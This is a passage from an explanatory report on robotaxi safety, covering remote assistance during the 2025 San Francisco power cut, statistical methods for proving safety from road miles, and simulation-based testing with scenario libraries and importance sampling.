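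Those 35 people can give 4,200 answers an hour. If each car stops until it gets an answer, the queue eventually levels off, because a waiting car sends no new questions. Each car would then drive for five minutes and wait about 38. Only about 350 of the 3,000 cars would be moving at any moment, and doubling the staff would raise that to only 700. Halving the number of questions would have the same effect, and a software change might do that much faster than a company could find 35 more trained people.

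### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes requested confirmation from a remote agent that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was much smaller. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests for confirmation created a backlog.

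Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic signals were out by noon, but the cars had little trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests to remote staff rose far above their usual level, and answers took longer. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m.

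Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo says some of these were ordinary traffic delays. In more than 96 percent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it.

Requests for help could easily exceed what remote staff can handle. For example, if all 829 cars had been in the area at once and each had needed 30 seconds of help every five minutes, they would have kept 83 people busy. Two months later, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for its entire fleet.

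*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another delayed a public transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides, because cars already stuck in the street still had to get out.

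More staff would not have solved everything. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. A Waymo spokesperson said that lost connections had delayed some confirmations, according to Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025), in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*

Waymo has since added an internal alert for a sudden rise in questions from cars about dark traffic signals, so it can respond sooner. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, which lets cars cross dark intersections there with fewer requests for confirmation. Reducing these requests makes sense because remote staff can answer only so many at once, but it also removes a human check from some crossings. Marking an area helps only if Waymo knows about the power cut.

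Fortune's article quotes Koopman calling the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. That seems mostly right, although the software's frequent requests to remote staff were part of the problem. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. In the next citywide problem, on July 4, 2026, several Waymo cars had to be towed after their batteries died in heavy traffic, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026).

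A surge does less harm if the cars wait somewhere safe. KrASIA's *China’s robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* describes a hailstorm in Beijing in September 2025, when robotaxis run by the Chinese company Pony.ai pulled over by themselves. A remote worker spent several hours checking the cars and calling their passengers. A car can usually wait that long at the roadside, but not in the middle of an intersection.

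### Koopman's four conditions

Koopman argues that remote assistance can make up for gaps in training only if four conditions are met. The car has to detect when it needs help, and the person who answers has to understand the scene. That person also needs enough time and control to solve the problem. Finally, the company has to keep dangerous human mistakes rare enough, because the car can't always catch them.

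Over-confident software has difficulty detecting when it needs help from remote staff. Waymo's cars could not request help with the freeway construction zones that they failed to recognise. During the power cut, the cars requested help too often. A developer can make the software request help whenever it is even slightly uncertain, which catches more mistakes on a normal day but produces a larger surge of requests during an event like the power cut.

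Understanding the scene may require more than live video. An agent may need to know whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back, or whether a pedestrian on the ground tripped or was hit. Waymo's rewind function should help with both.

Remote staff can get even a simple question wrong, as happened with a school bus in Austin on January 12, 2026. According to the NTSB, the agent wrongly told the software that the bus had no active signals, although it was daylight and the weather was clear. Markey's office asks whether the agent had received outdated video or lacked a US driver's licence. Outdated video looks unlikely to be the cause because the stop arms were still out when the car drove off, so slightly old video would also have shown them. A missing licence looks unlikely too, because the agent was working in Michigan and so probably had one. The NTSB has not yet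 determined the cause.

Remote staff are most useful when the car can safely stay where it is. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an agent called 911 and later directed the stopped car to the curb. This kind of human check was missing when Cruise's car moved off with a pedestrian underneath.

In emergencies, remote staff have less time and may not have enough control over the car. When a Waymo car blocked the ambulance on its way to the Austin shooting in March 2026, the company's staff could talk to a police officer but could not drive the car away. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that the officer took about 30 seconds to get into the car and nearly another minute to switch off the automated system and move it. Remote driving at low speed might have been quicker if an agent was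 free and the connection worked. At a March 2026 hearing, San Francisco officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to move its cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

The companies' assurances look weakest on the need to contain human mistakes. Several told Markey that their software would reject unsafe advice. That is believable when an agent suggests a path through a cyclist, because the sensors can detect the cyclist, but much less so when the agent is supplying a fact that the software could not establish by itself. In Koopman's example, an agent wrongly reports that a traffic light is green, and the software may have no good basis for rejecting the report.

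The illustrative fleet sends 3,000 requests an hour. If remote staff answered every request and were wrong once in 1,000 times, they would give three wrong answers an hour. Most would probably do no harm, but some could send a car past a school bus. Having a second person check the dangerous kinds of answer would help, but less than multiplying the two error rates suggests, because both people could misread the same unclear image.

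Waymo immediately withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake and requires more training before the agent returns to live work. It measures agents on speed as well as accuracy, which could encourage them to rush. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days, while Cruise required two weeks. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, whereas May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. The companies have not published error rates that would show whether these differences matter.

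### Whether remote staff are part of the driver

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) presents the developers' view that the car remains responsible for driving safely even when a person has given it advice. Remote agents do not watch the cars continuously and respond only when the software requests help. The software can reject their suggestions, and it handles all the steering, braking and collision avoidance. The audit company TÜV SÜD examined Waymo's programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's guidance on remote assistance, including the distinction between remote assistance and remote driving.

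Koopman's *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* replies that a person who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. Waymo calls such information "just one additional input", but Koopman points out that an accelerator pedal is also just an input to a modern car's computer. *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, also by Koopman, proposes replacing the choice between "driver" and "assistant" with six roles: operator, supervisor, decision-maker, responder, standby and maintainer. In these terms, the agent who answered the school-bus question was a decision-maker, and the one who called 911 in Santa Monica was a responder.

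Koopman is right that remote staff have a safety role, because their mistakes can be dangerous even if their answers are called advice. In Austin, the car had stopped correctly, but it drove past the bus after a remote agent gave it the wrong answer. Koopman goes too far, though, in suggesting that a Waymo car might count as Level 2 for the few tens of seconds in which it gets help. Unlike a Level 2 driver, a remote agent doesn't watch the road the whole time and can't brake.

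The developers' strongest argument is that their cars can stop safely if no remote staff answer. Stopping protects the passengers better than it protects the rest of the city, because a car stopped at a dark intersection may be unlikely to hit anyone but can still hold up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

### Whether fewer requests mean a smaller tail

Waymo told Markey that software improvements had "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile, although it kept the figures confidential. The long tail may be shrinking, but requests can also become less frequent for other reasons.

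The rate of requests to remote staff can fall even if the car gets no better at handling rare situations, most simply because engineers fix the common problems first. If a few familiar kinds of situation cause 95 of every 100 requests, fixing them would cut requests by 95 percent and leave every rare kind unsolved. The rate also falls if a company does more of its driving on easy roads or lets the software proceed when it is less certain, as Waymo's change for power cuts does. A worse system could even have a lower rate, because a car that confidently misreads a scene sends no request.

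Motional's figures are encouraging, but they don't show whether the total number of requests has fallen. Suppose its cars made 100 requests per 1,000 miles in 2022, 90 of them about unusual static obstacles. If the number of other requests stayed at ten, today's 6 percent share would mean fewer than one request about such obstacles and a total of about 11. But the total could also have stayed at 100, with 6 requests about such obstacles and 94 about other things. In both cases, Motional has become much better at dealing with one common kind of obstacle.

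A high rate of requests for remote help is not clear evidence of a large tail of rare situations either. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, said that reducing remote assistance much below 2 to 4 percent of the time had little financial benefit, and that human review was useful in some situations.

To learn about the tail, a company would have to sort its requests by kind and track how often new kinds appear per mile, as in Good's method. It would also have to check a random sample of drives without requests for times when the car should have made one. Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, expects robotaxis to need some human help through this decade and probably the next. That forecast is consistent with falling request rates, because even one request per 10,000 miles would mean about 400 a week for a fleet of Waymo's size.

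## Proving safety by counting road miles

A falling rate of requests for help doesn't prove that a car is safe. The most direct way to prove safety would be to drive the car until its record is clearly better than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016 how many miles that would take, and their method can be reused with a different failure rate.

### Three questions and their formulas

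Kalra and Paddock start from the 2013 US traffic death rate, H = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. They first use the zero-failure formula to calculate that driverless cars must drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than H.

A large fleet will have some deaths, so they next ask how many miles it takes to estimate its death rate to within 20 percent. If a fleet has x deaths, chance alone typically moves that count by about √x. The 95 percent margin of error is 1.96√x, or 1.96/√x as a share of the count. Setting this share to the desired precision δ gives the number of deaths needed, and dividing by the expected rate gives the miles:

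x = (1.96/δ)²

n = x/H

For a margin of 20 percent (δ = 0.2), x is 96 and n is 8.8 billion miles. Halving the margin to 10 percent would take four times as many miles.

Their last question is how many miles would show that the cars are safer than human drivers. A test can go wrong by passing a car that is no safer, and Kalra and Paddock allow a 5 percent chance of that. It can also fail a car that really is safer. The chance of avoiding this second mistake is the test's statistical power, which they set at 80 percent. If the car's true death rate is λ:

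n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(H − λ))²

The 1.645 comes from the 95 percent confidence level and the 0.842 from the 80 percent power. For a car 20 percent safer than human drivers, n is 11.3 billion miles. About 99 people would die during such a test, compared with 124 if human drivers covered the same distance. Dropping the 0.842 cuts the distance to 5 billion miles, but a car that was 20 percent safer would then fail the test half the time.

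The same formulas give much smaller answers for injuries and crashes, because these are more common.

| What the miles must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20 percent improvement, with 80 percent power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

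Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. At Waymo's pace of about 4 million miles a week, a test based on deaths would take about 55 years, but one based on injuries would take only nine months.

Waymo's Atlanta data had too little statistical power to show a reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Over 5.4 million miles, Waymo found 86 percent fewer injury crashes of all severities than the human benchmark, a statistically significant difference. But human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance, and about 30 percent of the time they would have none by chance. Even if Waymo had none, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

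### How the answer depends on the improvement

A large improvement is much easier to prove than a small one, but Kalra and Paddock's formula becomes unreliable for large improvements. It approximates the number of deaths with a bell curve, which they recommend only if the test is expected to produce more than 30 failures, in this case deaths. By their formula, the expected number of deaths falls below 30 once the improvement exceeds about 31 percent.

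An exact test uses the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count of rare, independent events. The tester chooses a distance and a maximum number of deaths so that a car only as safe as human drivers has at most a 5 percent chance of staying within that maximum, and the safer car has at least an 80 percent chance.

| True improvement | Kalra and Paddock's formula | Exact Poisson test | Deaths allowed in the exact test |
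|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 215 billion miles | 222 billion miles | About 2,300 |
| 20% | 11.3 billion | 12.9 billion | About 120 |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion | 12 |
| 80% | 177 million | 578 million | 2 |
| 90% | 70 million | 435 million | 1 |

In a test designed to detect an 80 percent lower death rate, a car would pass if it had two or fewer deaths over 578 million miles. A car at the human rate would average 6.3 deaths over that distance and pass about 5 percent of the time. A car with the lower rate would average 1.26 deaths and pass 87 percent of the time. At Waymo's pace, the test would take just under three years.

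The formula's figure of 177 million miles is too low, because even a car with no deaths needs 275 million. A car with the same death rate as human drivers would have a 14 percent chance of driving 177 million miles without a death, well above the permitted 5 percent. The approximation fails because it calculates the margin of error from √x. When x is zero, the margin is also zero, which wrongly implies that a car with no deaths so far has a true death rate of exactly zero.

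The 275-million-mile test also has low statistical power. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would pass it only 5 percent of the time, and one 80 percent safer would pass 55 percent of the time. A car would have to be about 93 percent safer to have an 80 percent chance of passing.

German figures lead to similar distances. In 2012, Germany had 3,375 fatal crashes over 709 billion km, or one every 210 million km. A car twice as safe would have to drive about 2.1 billion km (1.3 billion miles) to have a roughly even chance of proving that it was safer. On German motorways, which have one fatal crash every 662 million km, it would have to drive about 6.6 billion km. A developer that starts on the safest roads therefore has to drive further to prove that its car is safer.

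### What the formulas take for granted

The formulas assume that the car has the same chance of a death on every mile, regardless of what happened on the others. This requires that the software and the mix of driving conditions stay the same. Thomas (2016) points out in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle* that the cars must also drive under "the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers in the comparison. Miles driven by a fleet that avoids snow can provide evidence about safety on dry roads, but they provide little evidence about safety in winter.

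Failures may also come in clusters, as Waymo's freeway incidents did in spring 2026. If fatal failures always came in groups of three, with the same overall death rate, the groups would be three times as far apart as single failures. A fleet would then need about 824 million miles without a fatal failure instead of 275 million.

The formulas also treat the human rate as known. Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that it is uncertain and that accounting for this would require even more miles. Chance has little effect on the national figure, which comes from tens of thousands of deaths a year, but it matters much more for a local benchmark. In a city with 40 road deaths a year, chance alone would typically move the count by about 16 percent.

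The death rate from human driving can also change during a test lasting 55 years, so a fixed benchmark makes little sense. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the US road death rate rose by 23 percent during the pandemic, which is more than the 20 percent improvement the test is meant to detect.

Companies can also choose a benchmark that makes their cars look safer. Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that they might count only crashes that were mostly their car's fault, or compare easy driving with an average that includes dangerous roads. Driving more miles would make these comparisons more precise but wouldn't correct their bias.

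### What a software update does to past miles

Koopman also warns that each software update, perhaps as often as weekly, could invalidate the evidence from earlier miles. If a developer with Waymo's mileage updates its software every six weeks, each version drives about 24 million miles. Even with no deaths, those miles show only that the version's death rate is at most one per 8 million miles, about ten times the human rate. At that pace, a developer that restarts its count after each update will never prove that its cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers.

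Injury rates are easier to test. The exact test needs about 8 million miles, or two weeks of driving, to show that a version is 80 percent safer than the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The developer could do this for every version, although a low injury rate doesn't rule out a rare, deadly fault.

The alternative is to keep all the old miles, on the grounds that most updates change little and that engineers test for regressions before release. This can hide a dangerous change. Suppose the old software drove 275 million miles without a death, and the new version kills someone every 10 million miles. Over its first 20 million miles, the new version would probably cause about two deaths. The combined rate would be 0.68 deaths per 100 million miles, which still looks safer than human driving, even though the new version is more than eight times as dangerous as human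 driving.

The risk is real, since Waymo's school-bus violations began after a software release in August 2025. As Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put it, the possible harm from a bad fix is "unbounded". They also give a formula for how far to trust a process that has always worked. With no other information, after n successes in n attempts:

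Chance that the next attempt succeeds = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

By the same reasoning, 50 harmless software updates in a row would imply a 98 percent chance that the next will be harmless and about an even chance that at least one of the next 50 will do harm. Good regression testing should improve these odds, but the developer needs evidence of how often it misses a dangerous fault.

A trend in past failures can't prove that a car is safe either. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fitted several models of software improvement to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. After being corrected for past errors, the models predicted a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. Such forecasts help in planning tests, but if the latest update has made the car much worse, the models can't reflect that until the next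 failure.

### The impossibility arguments of 1993

Aviation engineers had faced the same problem decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure per 10 billion hours. Testing a single copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

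Some engineers hoped to shorten testing by extrapolating from how much each repair improved the software. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the target, and just finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years.

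Butler and Finelli called a system "ultrareliable" if it failed less than once per 10 million hours. Human drivers have about one death per 2.7 million hours, a little short of that standard, but a car 80 percent safer would meet it. Robotaxi fleets are large enough to test cars at this level. At an average of 15 mph, Waymo's cars drive about 14 million hours a year. At that rate, they would still need more than 200 years without a death to demonstrate Mobileye's target of one death per billion hours.

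Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the system, after a failure-free time t₀:

Chance of lasting a further time t without a failure = t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one-half. If miles replace hours, such an observer who has seen 275 million clean miles can expect only an even chance of another 275 million clean miles.

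They also had early evidence of a long tail of rare faults. In some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error once in 5,000 years of running time. In another system, total testing time had reached 22 times the average time between failures by the 40th failure. By the 130th, the average had more than tripled, and total testing time was 70 times that higher average.

"Impossibility" is a little too strong a word for these results. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stand by their basic message but deny having set a fixed numerical limit. What engineers can prove depends on the system and on how much evidence they can collect. With a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year, they can prove claims about deaths that they could not prove with a fleet of 100 cars, though mostly after the public has started riding in it.

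### Giving credit for earlier evidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out anything engineers knew about the car before the road test. Bayesian methods include that knowledge as a prior, which is a probability distribution for the failure rate, and then update it with the test results. When failures are very rare, the choice of prior can largely determine the answer.

Zhao and colleagues use a cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the car already meets an engineering goal ε, for example a death rate 100 times lower than the human rate. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the car after the test. With no deaths, the worst case is that the car either just meets its goal or is barely more dangerous than a human driver, because a much more dangerous car would probably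 have killed someone during the test. Solving their equation for the miles needed to reach a final confidence C gives:

n = ln[C/(1 − C) × (1 − θ)/θ]/(H − ε)

| Confidence before the test that the car is 100 times safer | Death-free miles needed for 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

Strong earlier evidence therefore cuts the 275 million miles by three-quarters, while weak evidence raises the requirement. The two methods measure slightly different things. Kalra and Paddock's 95 percent describes how rarely a bad car would pass the test, while the Bayesian figure is the probability that this particular car is good enough.

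By the same method, a single death would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion for an assessor who started at 90 percent. The increase is this large because Zhao and colleagues allow for the possibility that the car is almost perfect, with one death per 10¹⁵ miles. A death would be so unlikely in such a car that it would be strong evidence that the car is dangerous. If the assessor instead assumed that a car meeting the goal was exactly 100 times safer than human drivers, the requirement would be about 500 million miles. The requirement therefore depends heavily on an assumption that no road test could check.

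Similar methods can give partial credit for miles driven before a change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that moves from winter to summer driving with the same software. In their example, if the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones, and each further winter scenario adds less. They leave software updates for future work. Earlier miles would probably be harder to credit after an update, because weather records can show that summer has less rain, but there is no equally simple evidence that new software is no worse.

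Safety assessments also depend on how detailed the records are. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that can override the car's planned action. In their hypothetical log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes twice without need and twice fails to intervene when it should. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor would not know how many were missed interventions, which are the dangerous kind. They show that an assessor can end up too confident even when trying to allow for the missing detail.

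The hardest part is justifying the prior. Being 90 percent sure that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers is a much stronger claim than the one the road test is supposed to prove. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simulation, or from a simple backup system that can stop the car safely and that engineers can verify without relying on machine learning. They say that finding strong enough evidence is an unsolved problem.

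## Testing in simulation and with scenario libraries

Evidence gathered before a road test could shorten the test, and simulation is the most promising source of it. Developers can run thousands of dangerous situations overnight without putting anyone at risk, and repeat them after every software update. How well the results apply to real traffic depends on which situations the developer included and how closely the simulated road users and sensor data match the real ones.

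### Rerunning recorded drives and past crashes

The simplest kind of simulation runs new software on sensor data from an old drive. Waymo calls its large-scale version a simulated deployment. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company studies whether the car avoids crashes, completes its trips and follows the rules of the road.

If the new software drives differently from the old software, the recorded road users can't react to the change. Suppose that on the original drive another car followed 10 metres behind at the same speed. If the new software brakes at 4 metres per second squared where the old software held its speed, the recorded car runs into the simulated one after 2.2 seconds, though a real driver would probably have braked.

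*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo uses simulation to replay the moments after a safety driver takes over. If the simulated car's path overlaps with another road user's, Waymo discards that road user's recorded movement and uses a model based on human collisions and near misses to make them brake or swerve after a realistic delay. Waymo limits this to a short period because people's behaviour is much harder to model over a longer one.

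Researchers can also reconstruct a past crash and replace one of the drivers with software. Waymo has done this with fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, using synthetic sensor data. It has also tested NIEON, its benchmark model of an attentive, unimpaired human, in reconstructed fatal crashes. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) report that NIEON prevented 84 percent of the serious injury risk when responding to someone else's mistake. Matching NIEON is therefore a demanding target for Waymo's software.

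Crash records often lack details of how the vehicles moved beforehand, so a reconstruction includes some guesswork. A bigger problem is that crashes by human drivers include few of the mistakes that only software makes. If driverless cars prevented 90 of every 100 deaths but caused 20 of a new kind, 30 people would die, and reconstructions of those human crashes would account for only 10 of them.

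### Describing, varying and weighting scenarios

A scenario library is a catalogue of defined traffic situations that developers use as test cases. PEGASUS, a German research project on highway automation, introduced three levels of detail for describing these situations. ISO 34502, an international standard from 2022, adopted the same levels.

| Level | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
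| Functional | The situation in words | A slower car cuts in ahead |
| Logical | A range for each parameter | Gap of 5 to 50 metres, speed difference of 1 to 15 metres per second |
| Concrete | One value for each parameter | Gap of 10 metres, speed difference of 5 metres per second |

The parameters of a concrete scenario often determine how difficult it is. If the other car keeps a constant speed, the driverless car has to lose the speed difference v before it closes the gap d. Ignoring reaction time, the stopping-distance formula gives a required deceleration of v²/(2d). In the example, this is a gentle 1.25 metres per second squared. Doubling the speed difference raises it to 5 metres per second squared, which is hard braking.

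Testing every combination is impossible, since ten parameters with ten values each give 10 billion concrete scenarios. Waymo therefore tests representative ones. For example, when a car pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, it makes little difference whether the road has two lanes or five in that direction, so one version is enough.

To estimate a crash rate from a scenario library, a developer also has to know how often each situation occurs. Suppose a car encounters a certain kind of cut-in every 1,000 miles and crashes in one of every 10,000 such encounters. Suppose it also meets a wrong-way driver every million miles and crashes one time in ten. Each situation then causes one crash every 10 million miles. If the developer counted both situations equally, wrong-way drivers would appear to cause 1,000 times as many crashes as cut-ins.

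Under ISO 34502, a developer can either set a maximum rate of hazardous behaviour, which requires these frequencies, or compare the car with a reference driver, which doesn't. Waymo's collision avoidance tests use NIEON as the reference driver and don't weight scenarios by frequency. Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, the company ran more than 13,000 scenarios, sorted into 35 groups by type of conflict. A pedestrian or cyclist was involved in 48 percent of the scenarios. In every group, the software had to do at least as well as NIEON at avoiding both collisions and serious injuries, and Kusano and colleagues report that it did.

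This was a strict test in one respect, because NIEON gets the best result out of braking, swerving left and swerving right, whereas a human has to choose one. But the software could still do worse than NIEON in individual scenarios. The tests also covered only conflicts that another road user started, with all the car's equipment working. They are good evidence of how the car reacts in emergencies, but they can't show how often it would crash.

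Even a simple count of collisions can be hard to interpret. In one group of simulated pedestrian scenarios, a new release of Waymo's software had more collisions than the previous one. Waymo found that the new software braked earlier and harder, while the old software braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. The company considered the new behaviour more cautious and made no further changes, since the release still met the target.

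### What a library leaves out

A scenario library contains only situations that someone has imagined or recorded. Waymo starts with combinations of road users, manoeuvres and road features, compares them with crash databases, and adds scenarios for each new area. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars were 50 times as likely to encounter more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds as they were in Chandler. Waymo therefore staged scenes on a closed track in which one person suddenly steps out of a crowd.

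The company then checked the library against its road tests. It reviewed 419 cases in which a safety driver had taken over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have collided after another road user's mistake. The library did not cover 106 of them, or 25 percent. In 46 of the missing cases, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the library did not include.

Waymo added scenarios to fill these gaps, but Good's method suggests that many other gaps remained. If all 106 cases were of different kinds, about a quarter of the next such events would also be missing from the library. If the 46 parking cases were all of one kind and the other 60 were all different, the estimate would fall to 14 percent.

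Engineers can also tune the software to the scenarios in the library. Suppose a car fails 5 percent of all possible scenarios, and a library contains 1,000 of them. The car fails about 50, and the engineers fix each one so narrowly that nothing else improves. The car now passes every scenario in the library but still fails 5 percent of those outside it. Testing the car on 1,000 scenarios that the engineers had never seen would reveal this, because it would fail about 50 of those too.

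Waymo uses a fixed set of scenarios to compare one release with the next, and says engineers can also use it to test individual changes. This is convenient, but it makes it more important to have another set that is hidden from those engineers.

### A driving exam for Autoware

In October 2026 researchers, most of them at the University of Michigan, published a safety assessment that outsiders can run without access to a car's software. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. *Part II* (2026) applies it to Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system.

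Half of the assessment resembles a driving exam with 14 skills. To test how the software responds when a car cuts in, the researchers extracted 11,701 real cut-ins from a public dataset. They sorted possible cut-ins into risk levels by comparing the braking each would require with how hard human drivers brake. They left out trivial cases and unavoidable collisions and chose 36 cases from the rest, with more from the higher risk levels. The software drove each case three times and failed the skill if it collided even once.

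Autoware passed six of the 14 skills. The table shows some of the results.

| Skill | Cases | Runs ending in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to a car that cuts in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Unprotected left turn | 91 | 3% | Fail |
| Another vehicle joining a roundabout | 74 | 46% | Fail |
| Oncoming vehicle drifting into the lane | 51 | 71% | Fail |
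| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% | Fail |

The pedestrian results resemble the problem with Uber's system, which didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The researchers bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave it the true position of every road user, so poor detection can't explain its failures. The collision percentages don't show how often the car would crash in traffic, because the exam presents dangerous situations far more often than ordinary driving does.

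A pass is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers' calculation, which aimed for 95 percent confidence in each skill, assumes that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. Another of their tests casts doubt on this assumption, because Autoware got stuck in a small roundabout when an entering vehicle was in one particular position relative to it, but not when other vehicles merged slightly differently.

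Liu and colleagues also tried the exam on a real Tesla, using robotic platforms that carried a dummy car and a dummy child. The Tesla passed all ten cases at about 20 mph. The researchers present the test as a demonstration of the method. Ten passes rule out only failure rates above about one in four. The results are older than they look, since *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) already described track tests in May 2025.

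### Making dangerous situations more common

A simulator that reproduces ordinary traffic has the same problem as a road test, because nearly all of the driving is uneventful. Accelerated evaluation makes dangerous situations more frequent and then corrects the result mathematically, usually with importance sampling.

Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in real traffic, and c(x) the chance that the car crashes in it. Adding up all the situations gives the crash rate:

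Crash rate = Σ p(x)c(x)

Now let q(x) be the probability of the same situation in the test. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the total unchanged:

Crash rate = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × c(x)

This is the average result of tests drawn from q, with each crash weighted by p(x)/q(x). After n tests, the estimate is therefore the sum of the crashes' weights divided by n.

In the invented example below, each test is one mile of driving and contains one situation.

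| Situation | Real probability p | Test probability q | Weight p/q | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 0.9989 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Hard cut-in | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 1 in 100 |
| Driver running a red light | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 0.0004 | 1 in 10 |

The true crash rate is 0.001 × 0.01 + 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00002 per mile, or 20 crashes per million miles. In 10,000 miles of ordinary simulation, the car would most likely have no crashes. In 10,000 accelerated miles, it would meet about 2,500 hard cut-ins and crash in 25, and meet about 2,500 red-light runners and crash in 250. The weighted total is 25 × 0.004 + 250 × 0.0004, or 0.2 crashes. Dividing by 10,000 miles gives 20 crashes per million miles, which matches the true rate.

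This estimate would typically vary by about 10 percent through chance. Ordinary simulation would need about 4.6 million miles to be as precise, so the test is about 460 times faster.

The correction works only if q gives some probability to every situation in which the car could crash. Suppose the tester forgets red-light runners and splits the tests evenly between ordinary traffic and cut-ins. The estimate would then be 10 crashes per million miles, half the true rate. Running more of the same tests would make the estimate more precise without correcting it, and nothing in the results would reveal the omission.

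A probability that is merely too small is almost as bad. If red-light runners made up one in 100,000 tests, each crash with one would have a weight of 10. About 99 percent of the time, 10,000 tests would include no such crash, and the estimate would be around 10 per million miles. The rest of the time, a single crash would raise the estimate to about 1,000 per million. No single result would be close to the true rate, although the average over many repetitions would be correct.

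One protection is defensive sampling, which draws a fixed share of the tests from real traffic. If that share is half, no weight in this example can exceed 2, so one crash cannot distort the result as badly. However, the method still finds unexpected failures only half as fast as ordinary simulation would.

### Feng and colleagues' experiments

Real traffic involves many vehicles, each making a new choice every moment. If a test changes the probabilities of several choices, their weights multiply. If it makes a cut-in 100 times more likely and a hard stop 50 times more likely, a crash that follows both counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. Changing every vehicle's behaviour would make the weights vary so much that the estimate would be useless.

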